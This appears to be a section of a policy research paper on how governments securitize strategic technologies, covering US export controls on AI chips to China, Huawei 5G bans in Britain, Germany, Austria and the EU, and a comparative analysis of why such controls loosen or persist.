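In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE could not replace its American chips, and within a month it had stopped most of its business. President Trump then agreed to a new settlement. The episode showed the American and Chinese governments how much damage a cut-off could do.

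Several stages of chip production depend on a few suppliers. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips sold on the open market. Three companies provide most of the software for laying out a chip. Lithography machines then use light to print the pattern onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. American and Japanese companies make most of the other essential machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

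A state can use a bottleneck as a weapon only if customers cannot switch suppliers quickly and the state can command the supplier. The US government could order Nvidia to stop selling to China. To restrict ASML, it needed the Dutch government, which since 2019 has withheld permission to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. To restrict TSMC, it used the foreign direct product rule.

Under this rule, American export law covers a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. The rule dates from 1959 but mattered little for most of its history. In 2020 the United States extended it to chips made for Huawei, a Chinese company whose network equipment was also under American restrictions, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2022 the United States added a version for advanced computing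 chips. Because almost every advanced factory uses American machines, the rule covers almost every advanced chip. A foreign manufacturer that ignores it risks losing the American machines, parts and software it needs to operate.

### One chip under the rule

Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models, shows how this works. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), scores chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H200:

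1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A score of 4,800 is enough to bring a data centre chip under control, so the H200 is well over the limit.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan from an American design, using American software and machines. If a trading company in Singapore buys a server containing the chip and wants to resell it to a Chinese firm, the company needs an American licence, even if the chip has never been in the United States. Officials refuse such licences by default.

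The same chip is more likely to get a license if it is shipped through the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States to China. An independent American laboratory must first test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China will total no more than half of those to American customers, so China can receive at most one in three of the H200s sold in the two countries. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

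The United States also takes 25 per cent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they leave for China, which helps the case for treating the payment as an import tariff.

The rule also reaches chips that Chinese companies design themselves. In 2024 TSMC found that chips it had made for a Chinese customer matched parts of a Huawei AI processor. In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company gives them reason to think otherwise. BIS narrowed those exceptions in November 2026.

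### The controls since 2022

| Date | American measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls on Nvidia's modified chips for China, and on exports to more than 40 other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory and more foreign-made machines | Tighter |
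| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule would end | Looser |
| July 2025 | Approval of H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

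Nvidia kept designing chips to fit the limits. The 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which scored about 2,400 but had fast memory that made it good at running finished models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales too, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

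The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could each buy up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Small orders did not count towards this limit, and approved data centre operators could exceed it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of certain advanced AI models.

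Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it and removed it from the regulations only in November 2026, so its end is poor evidence that security controls recede. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the rule, also introduced licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of them in the rule's middle group.

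The November 2026 rule was mainly meant to control rented computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H200 could therefore use thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre. A licence is now required if a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

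By early December 2026 the main rules were these:

| Transaction | American position |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips, from the United States to China | Licence, decided case by case |
| More powerful chips to China, or restricted chips sent there from a third country | Licence, normally refused |
| Restricted chips for Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centres anywhere that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Licence, decided case by case; existing providers have 90 days to obtain one |
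| Restricted chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, except for American-owned companies if the exporter reports the sale |

The data centre rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because BIS sees less danger in them. It uses threat logic to justify controlling the rest, citing the risk that China and other adversaries will use AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that security officials took the lead.

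As with satellites, the government tightened controls just after a scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned in November, later returned to the post, and in December answered senators' questions about chip smuggling to China. But lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

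### Why sell chips to a rival?

The government still controls the trade, so the renewed sales do not amount to desecuritization. Officials decide each application, limit the volume and ask who will use the chips. BIS also gave a security reason for the January 2026 change, saying that it would preserve the benefits of American leadership in AI.

Bargaining explains more about the H200 decision, which followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in October 2025. Afterward, the United States also suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, while China suspended new controls on minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the American suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027, which keeps the rule available as a threat. But the United States tightened chip controls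 in November, just before another meeting with Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports. A government that was only trading concessions might have avoided doing so. It may have wanted a stronger position in the talks, or thought the loophole was too dangerous to leave open.

Some officials instead saw a rival's dependence as useful for security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Huang had argued that the United States was better off if China relied on American chips than if it did without them. On this view, sales keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, deprive Huawei of customers and pay for American research. This reasoning is close to two of Ding and Dafoe's logics, since sales would add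 to an American lead and preserve a Chinese dependency.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise as broadly as possible. Dodge and Hochberg think the bottlenecks will last five to ten years. Whether denial is worthwhile therefore depends partly on when AI will matter most. If the decisive advances come within that period, denial could be worth the lost sales. If the contest lasts for decades, American companies may lose the Chinese market and Chinese companies will have a reason to replace them.

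Keeping a rival dependent works as a strategy only if the rival accepts the dependence, and officials weaken the strategy by announcing it. After Lutnick's remark, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator then banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Sales later resumed. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

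A combination of bargaining and this different theory of security seems to best explain the renewed sales. The sales are only partial evidence against the strong claim. Commercial interests clearly influenced the policy, but Nvidia had to present its sales as good for national security to get them approved.

### The computing gap

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. In October 2025, Phenomenal World put that year's spending at $320 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft combined, and at an expected $98 billion for all of China. It also reported that many new Chinese data centres were underused, so a chip shortage was not the only thing holding China back.

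Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but American companies spend so much that they would probably lead even without export controls. The controls on chipmaking machines still help explain why China cannot simply make more chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, its manufacturers have to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips.

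Controls on finished chips have been less effective. The research company SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026). That is roughly a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The company also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so the rule is already costly for suppliers.

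Opponents of the controls often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed either way, because DeepSeek had either managed without American chips or obtained them illegally. But DeepSeek may have bought its chips legally, since it reported training the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The model's success is therefore weak evidence about how well the later controls work. It does show that a company can do a great deal with limited computing power, although a lab with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers.

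### China's own bottlenecks

China has responded partly by spending on its own industry. In 2024 it set up a third state fund for semiconductors, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The government's instructions not to buy Nvidia's chips serve the same purpose by guaranteeing customers for Huawei and other domestic designers, even when Nvidia's chips are better.

China has also used bottlenecks of its own. It refines most of the world's gallium, which some chips contain, and most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. Within weeks, magnet shortages forced some foreign carmakers to stop production lines. In October 2025 China announced that even goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per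 cent of their value. This rule was much like the American approach to chips. China suspended it, along with other measures, after the Trump–Xi summit.

Phenomenal World argues that China is better placed to win a war of attrition over supply chains. That seems right for the first few months, since a factory without magnets stops almost at once, while a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has. Over several years the advantage probably reverses. Other countries have rare earths and know how to refine them, just as German chemists already knew how to replace Chilean nitrates in 1914. ASML, by contrast, needed about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a working product.

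## Telecommunications: the same equipment, judged differently by different states

Huawei, whose chip supply the United States has tried to cut off since 2019, is also one of the world's largest makers of telephone network equipment. Some governments have stopped their operators from buying this equipment, in a dispute over fifth-generation mobile networks (5G), which operators began building in about 2019. Many countries had to decide about the same Huawei products within a few years, so comparing their decisions is a better test of inevitability than following any one country.

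### Why networks worry governments

A mobile network has a core, which identifies customers and directs their calls and data, and an access network of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones. Anyone who controls the core can copy traffic, find out whom the police are wiretapping, or shut down the service. A base station handles only local traffic, but losing thousands at once would cut off much of a country.

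The supplier also stays involved after the sale. It sends software updates for as long as the equipment is in use, so the equipment can change after passing an inspection. Operators depend on the supplier to fix difficult faults, and a few pay it to run their networks day to day. Changing suppliers is slow. BT and Vodafone said they needed at least five years to remove Huawei's equipment from British networks, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. A government that allows a foreign supplier into its networks is therefore taking a risk on how the supplier's home government will behave for years ahead.

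All of this applies to any supplier, but governments singled out Huawei and its smaller competitor ZTE largely because they are Chinese. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published five reasons for calling Huawei a high-risk vendor (NCSC, 2020). Only one was the poor quality of Huawei's engineering. Two concerned the Chinese state, which had carried out cyberattacks on Britain and could use a 2017 law to order the company to act against British interests. The others were Huawei's large share of the British market and the American sanctions against it. The German government considered Huawei and ZTE to be controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Bundestag's *Ausbau chinesischer 5G-Komponenten im deutschen Mobilfunknetz*, a set of parliamentary questions.

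A supplier's nationality is an imperfect guide to security risk. In the *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, Dominic Raab told Parliament that the most serious recent attack on British telecoms had come from Russia, although British networks contained no Russian equipment.

The governments that restricted Huawei still wanted 5G, and expected operators to build it with equipment from companies such as Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. For security reasons, these governments restricted who could sell the technology, but they left operators to decide most of what to do with it. The 5G dispute is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that security comes to dominate every strategic technology.

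### Four governments

| Country and date | Decision | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019–20 | No federal subsidies for Huawei or ZTE equipment; payments to small operators to remove it | Risk to national security | $4.98 billion (estimate) |
| United Kingdom, January 2020 | Huawei kept out of the core and capped at 35 per cent elsewhere | Risk manageable within limits | Up to £1 billion and a year's delay |
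| United Kingdom, July 2020 | No new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020; all of it removed by the end of 2027 | American chip rule made future equipment too hard to check | Up to £2 billion and two to three years' delay, including January's |
| Germany, July 2024 | Huawei and ZTE out of the core by the end of 2026; key management software replaced by the end of 2029 | Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Probably small in the core, where little Huawei equipment remained |
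| Austria, as of November 2026 | No general ban | Existing security rules, under which the regulator approved the equipment | None yet; one operator puts large-scale replacement at several hundred million euros |

The United States had the least to lose, because its largest operators had bought little from Huawei. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred operators from spending certain federal subsidies on companies it considered a security risk, and named Huawei and ZTE in June 2020. Congress had told the FCC that March to pay small operators to replace the two companies' equipment, but at first provided only $1.9 billion, 38 per cent of the estimated cost. It authorised the rest in December 2024, nearly five years after ordering the programme. By June 2026 operators had certified that the work was complete in 53 of 126 projects,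 according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

Germany's decision was milder than it sounded. The interior ministry announced contracts with the three main operators that set the two deadlines (BMI, 2024). Operators had already begun replacing Huawei in their core networks years earlier, and ZTE was not in German networks at all (heise online, *5G networks*). The contracts let operators keep Huawei's antennas and base stations if they replaced critical functions of the software that controls them. But in November 2026 Germany's network regulator was considering whether to class base stations as sensitive components, which could push Huawei out altogether, according to *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* (Semlali, 2026).

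Austrian networks still contain Chinese equipment. In Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), Magenta, one of the three main operators, says that the national regulator has approved the components it uses, and opposes excluding manufacturers solely because of where they come from. Its competitor Drei says that Austria already has strict security rules. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in the story, but it quotes named executives.

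### What British inspectors found

Britain had better evidence about Huawei than most countries. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury had examined the company's products for security flaws. Huawei owned the centre, but the NCSC directed it, and its 39 staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. An oversight board reported on the results every year.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Some products ran on an operating system that its maker no longer fully supported, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. Huawei repaired specific flaws in some broadband equipment but introduced another major one in the process. The equipment's code was so poor that the NCSC then made Huawei rewrite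 it.

Inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks. To check, they had to rebuild a product's software from its source code and compare the result with what Huawei had delivered, which they had managed for eight product builds. The four British operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the inspectors had to examine each one.

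Any capable attacker with enough access could have used the flaws to read traffic or stop parts of a network from working. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and as far as it knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain. In its report the following year, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) said that Huawei had repaired many individual faults but had not improved the overall quality of its engineering.

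These reports are good evidence that Huawei was careless, but they do not support the charge that China planted backdoors in its equipment. They do not rule it out either, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. A hostile government can also exploit flaws it did not plant. Inspectors could not discover what Beijing might order Huawei to do in ten years. Britain had no similar public inspections of Ericsson or Nokia, so the reports do not show how much worse Huawei was than its competitors.

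### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 the NCSC thought it could manage the risk from Huawei. The 35 per cent cap balanced that risk against the danger that excluding Huawei completely would leave operators dependent on very few suppliers. In May the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei.

The NCSC explained in a technical summary why this mattered in Britain. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which would probably introduce new faults. Or it could try to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. In either case the inspectors would face unfamiliar products, and they might not receive the designs. The centre in Banbury belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on an American blacklist, so the new rule appeared to stop Huawei from sending its own inspectors what they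 needed. The NCSC was trying to move the centre into a separate company.

The NCSC advised operators to stop buying the affected 5G equipment. It was still prepared to oversee equipment already in use, including 5G equipment, but the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. In his *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, linked the removal to demands from members of Parliament. The chip rule therefore explains the ban on buying new equipment better than it explains the removal of existing equipment.

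*The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes the decision as giving in to the United States and to Conservative members of Parliament. That is partly right, but besides lobbying, the United States had changed the facts on which British experts based their advice.

The UK government also distrusted Huawei in fixed broadband, but it moved more slowly there. It gave full-fibre operators up to two years to stop buying from the company, because they would otherwise have depended on a single supplier, according to its *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

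### The European Union's search for a common rule

In January 2020, EU governments and the European Commission agreed on a "toolbox" of voluntary measures for 5G security, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used legal powers to restrict such suppliers, according to the Commission. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) presents the Commission's January 2026 proposal as the next step after the toolbox.

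The proposal would make removal compulsory. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* explains that the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then identify high-risk suppliers by their links to it. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* says that the Commission would set deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later.

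Operators objected to the cost, which their trade body, the GSMA, put at up to €40 billion, about four times the Commission's estimate (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*). Both sides have an incentive to skew their estimates, operators upward and the Commission downward. Governments then asked for a more flexible deadline that would take account of the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

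In late November 2026 EU governments also dropped the power to designate countries, for fear of Chinese retaliation (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act : l'UE renoncerait à classer la Chine*, 2026). They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment in the proposal, which is not yet law, and the EU is still trying to remove Huawei from critical systems (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). Governments had begun to speak of risk instead of threat, but Huawei's prospects had changed much less.

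### What explains the differences

Huawei's engineering cannot explain why countries reached different decisions, because they were buying from the same company and could all read the British reports. The chip rule explains the timing of Britain's reversal, but not the differences between countries. It affected Huawei's products everywhere, yet Germany waited another four years and Austria imposed no ban.

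Ties with the United States fit the pattern better. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Australia barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, and Canada did so in 2022. Germany is an American ally outside that group, and Austria is neutral. These ties probably mattered because of political pressure more than any danger to shared secrets, since Raab said the design of Britain's public networks had nothing to do with how it exchanged classified data.

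The amount of Huawei equipment already in use and trade with China seem to have affected how strictly and how quickly governments restricted the company. Operators with a lot of Huawei equipment needed years to replace it. European governments also had reason to worry about Chinese retaliation. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, Ericsson's share of new 5G contracts in China fell sharply. However, it is impossible to fully separate these influences with so few countries to compare, because the closest American allies were also among those most willing to risk a dispute with China.

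The weak claim of inevitability holds here, since even Austria applies security rules to its networks. The evidence for the strong claim is better in the United States and Britain, where governments accepted large costs and delays for security, than in Austria, where Chinese suppliers have stayed. Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably answer that Germany and the EU are still moving towards tighter rules.

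### Common standards since 1865

Rival states cooperated on telecommunications long before they argued about Huawei. In 1865, 20 states signed a treaty in Paris that set common rules for telegraphy and founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They included Austria and Prussia, which went to war with each other the following year. Before the treaty, clerks often had to write out a telegram at a border and hand it to colleagues on the other side, because national systems did not connect. The treaty also allowed a government to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state.

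The ITU is now a United Nations agency, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that countries do not disrupt one another's signals, and publishes technical standards. The NCSC used ITU standards to define the fibre equipment covered by its advice on high-risk vendors. ITU members need only agree on how their separate networks connect, whereas INTELSAT members had to share one network. Manufacturers can use the standards to make their equipment work together without any country having to buy from a supplier it distrusts.

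States can still compete over standards. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed that the ITU develop new internet protocols, which Western critics feared would give governments more control over users. The ITU did not adopt the plan. The United States still wanted its companies to work with Huawei on standards, because it feared losing influence if they withdrew. In June 2020, a month after extending the chip rule, the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a licence.

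## Which factors slowed or reversed security control

The United States made a small exception to its tightening policy on Huawei when it let American companies share technology with the company in standards bodies. Governments retreated much further in some of the other cases. The table below compares all five technologies. "Peak level" is the highest level of securitization each technology reached, on a scale that runs from official language to licensing and bans, and then to secrecy, compulsion or state control.

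| Technology | Trigger | Main instrument | Peak level | What loosened control | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Outside researchers published strong methods | Export licences | Licensing, with a few short-lived secrecy orders | Lost sales, foreign products, a lawsuit, security officials' second thoughts | Product reviews, embargoes, demands for police access |
| Satellites | American companies advised China after failed launches | Munitions licences | Licensing | Lost sales, a review by the Defense and State Departments | Ban on sales to China, strict control of spy satellites |
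| Biotechnology | Wartime weapons work; later the anthrax letters, accidents and rivalry with China | Laboratory rules and grant conditions | State control, in weapons programmes | Nixon's renunciation, for weapons only | Pathogen controls, which have grown since 2001 |
| Semiconductors | Cold War, then Japanese competition, then rivalry with China | Export licences | Licensing that reaches foreign factories | End of the Cold War, American industry's recovery; later, bargaining with China | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
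| Telecommunications | Chinese companies supplied 5G equipment | Supplier bans | Bans, with compulsory removal in Britain | Cost and fear of retaliation, in parts of Europe | Restrictions in the United States, Britain and Germany |

Governments imposed lasting secrecy and control only on the military side of these technologies, in weapons laboratories, spy satellites and the NSA. On the commercial side, they seldom went beyond licensing and bans.

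### What counts as a reversal

A government can drop a licence requirement without returning the issue to ordinary politics. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, reviewed studies of issues that had left the security agenda and found four forms of desecuritization. She calls them ideal types, and one case can combine several.

The fullest form of reversal is rearticulation, in which people settle the grievance that made an issue a security matter. Denmark and Germany did this with their border after a referendum in 1920. The alarm over Japanese chips ended in a similar way, because American companies recovered and the worry about depending on Japan faded. The case of encryption exports comes fairly close, because officials came to see strong encryption as protection for American businesses, and the arguments that followed took place largely in public. But the original grievance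 remained, because police and intelligence agencies still wanted to read messages.

In replacement, one issue leaves the security agenda as another joins it. The law that let the president ease satellite exports to friendly countries also closed off exports to China. Hansen suggests asking whether anything besides the identity of the enemy has changed in such cases. In this one, trade with 36 countries also became easier. Andreas Behnke, a theorist she discusses, thinks a new threat must always replace the old one, because political communities need enemies. The history of chips does not support this for a single technology, since about two decades passed between the end of the alarm over Japan and the campaign against Chinese companies. Behnke could reply that terrorism filled the gap. Hansen accepts that evidence cannot settle such a general claim.

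Hansen's third form is change through stabilisation, as in Cold War détente. Rivals accept each other as legitimate and stop discussing an issue in terms of security, though their larger conflict continues. The renewed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China do not fit this form, because BIS still justifies them by their effect on national security. Officials cannot desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. The Defense and State Departments likewise supported looser satellite rules by arguing that the old ones did not make the country safer, which leaves security officials free to change their minds.

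The last form, silencing, occurs when an issue drops out of discussion while some people remain in danger. Hansen's example is post-war Sierra Leone, where aid programmes treated male former fighters as a security problem and funded them, but treated women who had fought as victims. The weak export-grade ciphers were a similar case, since few people discussed them after 2000 but they left internet users exposed for another 15 years. The NSA's secret weakening of encryption standards does not count as desecuritization, because the security measure continued and only the public argument stopped.

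By these standards, control over commercial technology has been substantially reversed twice, for encryption in 2000 and for satellite sales to friendly countries in 2014. The loosening of Cold War controls on computers and chipmaking machines in the 1990s is a less clear third case. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also a reversal, but it ended a military programme rather than lifting controls on trade. The H200 sales are a partial loosening.

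### Testing the possible causes

Writers on these cases have suggested eight causes of loosened controls, but none accounts for every case. For each one, governments sometimes kept or tightened controls when it was present, or loosened them when it was absent.

| Possible cause | Present when control loosened | Present when control stayed or tightened | Absent when control loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
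| Foreign availability | Encryption, satellites | Satellites before 2013 | H200 chips |
| Commercial weight | Encryption, satellites, chips | Chips since 2022, Huawei in Britain | Biological weapons |
| Courts | Encryption | Bird flu papers in the Netherlands | Satellites, chips |
| Organised researchers | Encryption, biological weapons | Pathogen research in 2026 | Satellites, chips |
| Early renunciation of military use | Biological weapons | Soviet weapons programme, pathogen laws since 2001 | Encryption, satellites, chips |
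| Calmer rivalry | Encryption, chips in the 1990s | Satellites in 1999 | Satellites in 2014 |
| Measured economic harm | Encryption, satellites | Satellites before 2013, Huawei in Britain | Biological weapons |
| Allies who refuse to follow | Satellites | Cold War controls before 1994, Huawei in the United States | H200 chips |

Almost every case involved a commercially important technology and measured harm from controls, so these factors cannot explain why some controls ended and others did not. They may still be necessary for lifting controls, since no government in these cases did so without pressure from industry. But officials often accept this harm. For example, the satellite industry had figures on its losses by 2001, and Congress did not act until 2013.

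Foreign availability weakens export controls, but it makes banning a foreign supplier easier because domestic buyers have alternatives, as British operators did when they had to give up Huawei.

Courts and researchers made the most difference when the state was trying to control knowledge. Alter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, notes that American officials have repeatedly tried to restrict academic work and that universities have pushed back each time. As a result, fundamental and published research remains free of export controls. Researchers also resist control more successfully when companies support them. Leung found that cryptographers largely sided with firms against the government, whereas biologists quarrelled with firms over patents. Biologists also depend on federal grants, so the government could stop the pathogen experiments in 2026 by withdrawing money, without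 licensing anyone's speech.

Governments that renounce a technology's use in weapons early have one less reason to control it. Leung argues that the ban on biological weapons discouraged governments from seeking military leadership in biotechnology for decades, and that the US Defense Department began investing in the field only recently. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an exception. The ban also did not reduce the fear that terrorists or careless laboratories would misuse biotechnology, and that fear led to most of the later US rules.

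Calmer relations between rivals explain the general period of a reversal better than its exact date. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how American officials pressed for wider controls through CoCom, the Cold War export committee, after the Korean War broke out and again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. CoCom closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, but in that same calm decade a domestic scandal led Congress to put satellites back on the munitions list.

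Allied resistance can even lead to tighter control. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced the improvement to milling machines from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Lind and Mastanduno report that Washington, frustrated with enforcement, imposed controls on its allies, which caused political crises. Allies have been more cooperative over chips. By early 2023, according to War on the Rocks, Japan and the Netherlands had adopted controls aimed at China without naming it.

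Retaliation and the fear of it have also slowed or reversed security control. An issue brief, *Export Controls Beyond Security*, attributes the American suspension of the rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries to Chinese pressure over rare earths. Fear of retaliation also led EU governments to drop their plan to designate whole countries as security concerns. Retaliation requires a rival that controls a bottleneck of its own, which may be why it played little part in the older reversals.

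Before each of the main reversals, in 1969, 2000 and 2014, at least some of the people responsible for national security had concluded that the existing policy added little to it or harmed it. Nixon had nuclear weapons and did not need biological weapons as well. Weak encryption exposed American banks, and the satellite rules drove allies to buy from other suppliers. Economic losses seem to have mattered most when officials could present them as damage to security.

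### Hawks and the "Run Faster" coalition

The political scientist Hugo Meijer has studied how such arguments succeed or fail in Washington. His *Trading with the enemy* (2016), a history of American controls on exports to China since 1979, describes a contest between two coalitions. It draws on 199 interviews he conducted, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables.

The Control Hawks want tight restrictions. Alter reports that Meijer places them mainly in Congress, with some support in think tanks and among career and former Pentagon officials. The rival Run Faster coalition emerged in the 1990s and absorbed an older group that mainly wanted access to the Chinese market. Kastner (2016), reviewing the book for *The China Quarterly*, sets out the newer coalition's reasoning:

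1. The United States no longer dominates many technologies, and other countries are less willing to restrict sales to China.
2. Strict American controls therefore send business to foreign competitors.
3. Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial technology, so a weaker American industry eventually means a weaker American military.
4. The country is safer if its companies sell abroad and innovate faster than their competitors, even if China learns something from the products.

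Someone who accepts the first three steps can still reject the fourth. If a product would soon help China's armed forces a great deal, the damage from selling it could outweigh the benefit of decades of extra research funded by the sale. The dispute is therefore partly about how large these two effects would be and when they would occur, and nobody can measure either well.

Meijer's account, which focuses on who has influence over policy, explains the timing of policy changes better than the properties of the technologies do. Controls on commercial satellites were loosened in 1996, tightened in 1999 and loosened again in 2014, without matching changes in how dangerous the satellites were. Nvidia's H20 chip did not change in the three months between the Trump administration's halt to Chinese sales and its approval of them. Satellites are weak evidence for Meijer, because they were one of the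 cases from which he developed his account. Encryption is a fairer test, because it is not among the book's main subjects. The account fits it well, since companies prevailed once they had a security argument and some support inside the government.

Alter raises a good objection. Critics of unilateral controls were already making similar arguments in the 1960s, and by the 1970s they could point to Japan as an alternative supplier, so these arguments alone cannot explain why reform succeeded when it did. She gives much of the credit to Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, whose public support for reform made it harder for hawks in Congress to resist. The Defense, State and Commerce Departments were aligned on reform then, but she considers that an exception and says the hawks' view never went away. She also thinks Meijer is unfair to the older pro-trade camp, many of whose members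 believed trade would make the United States safer.

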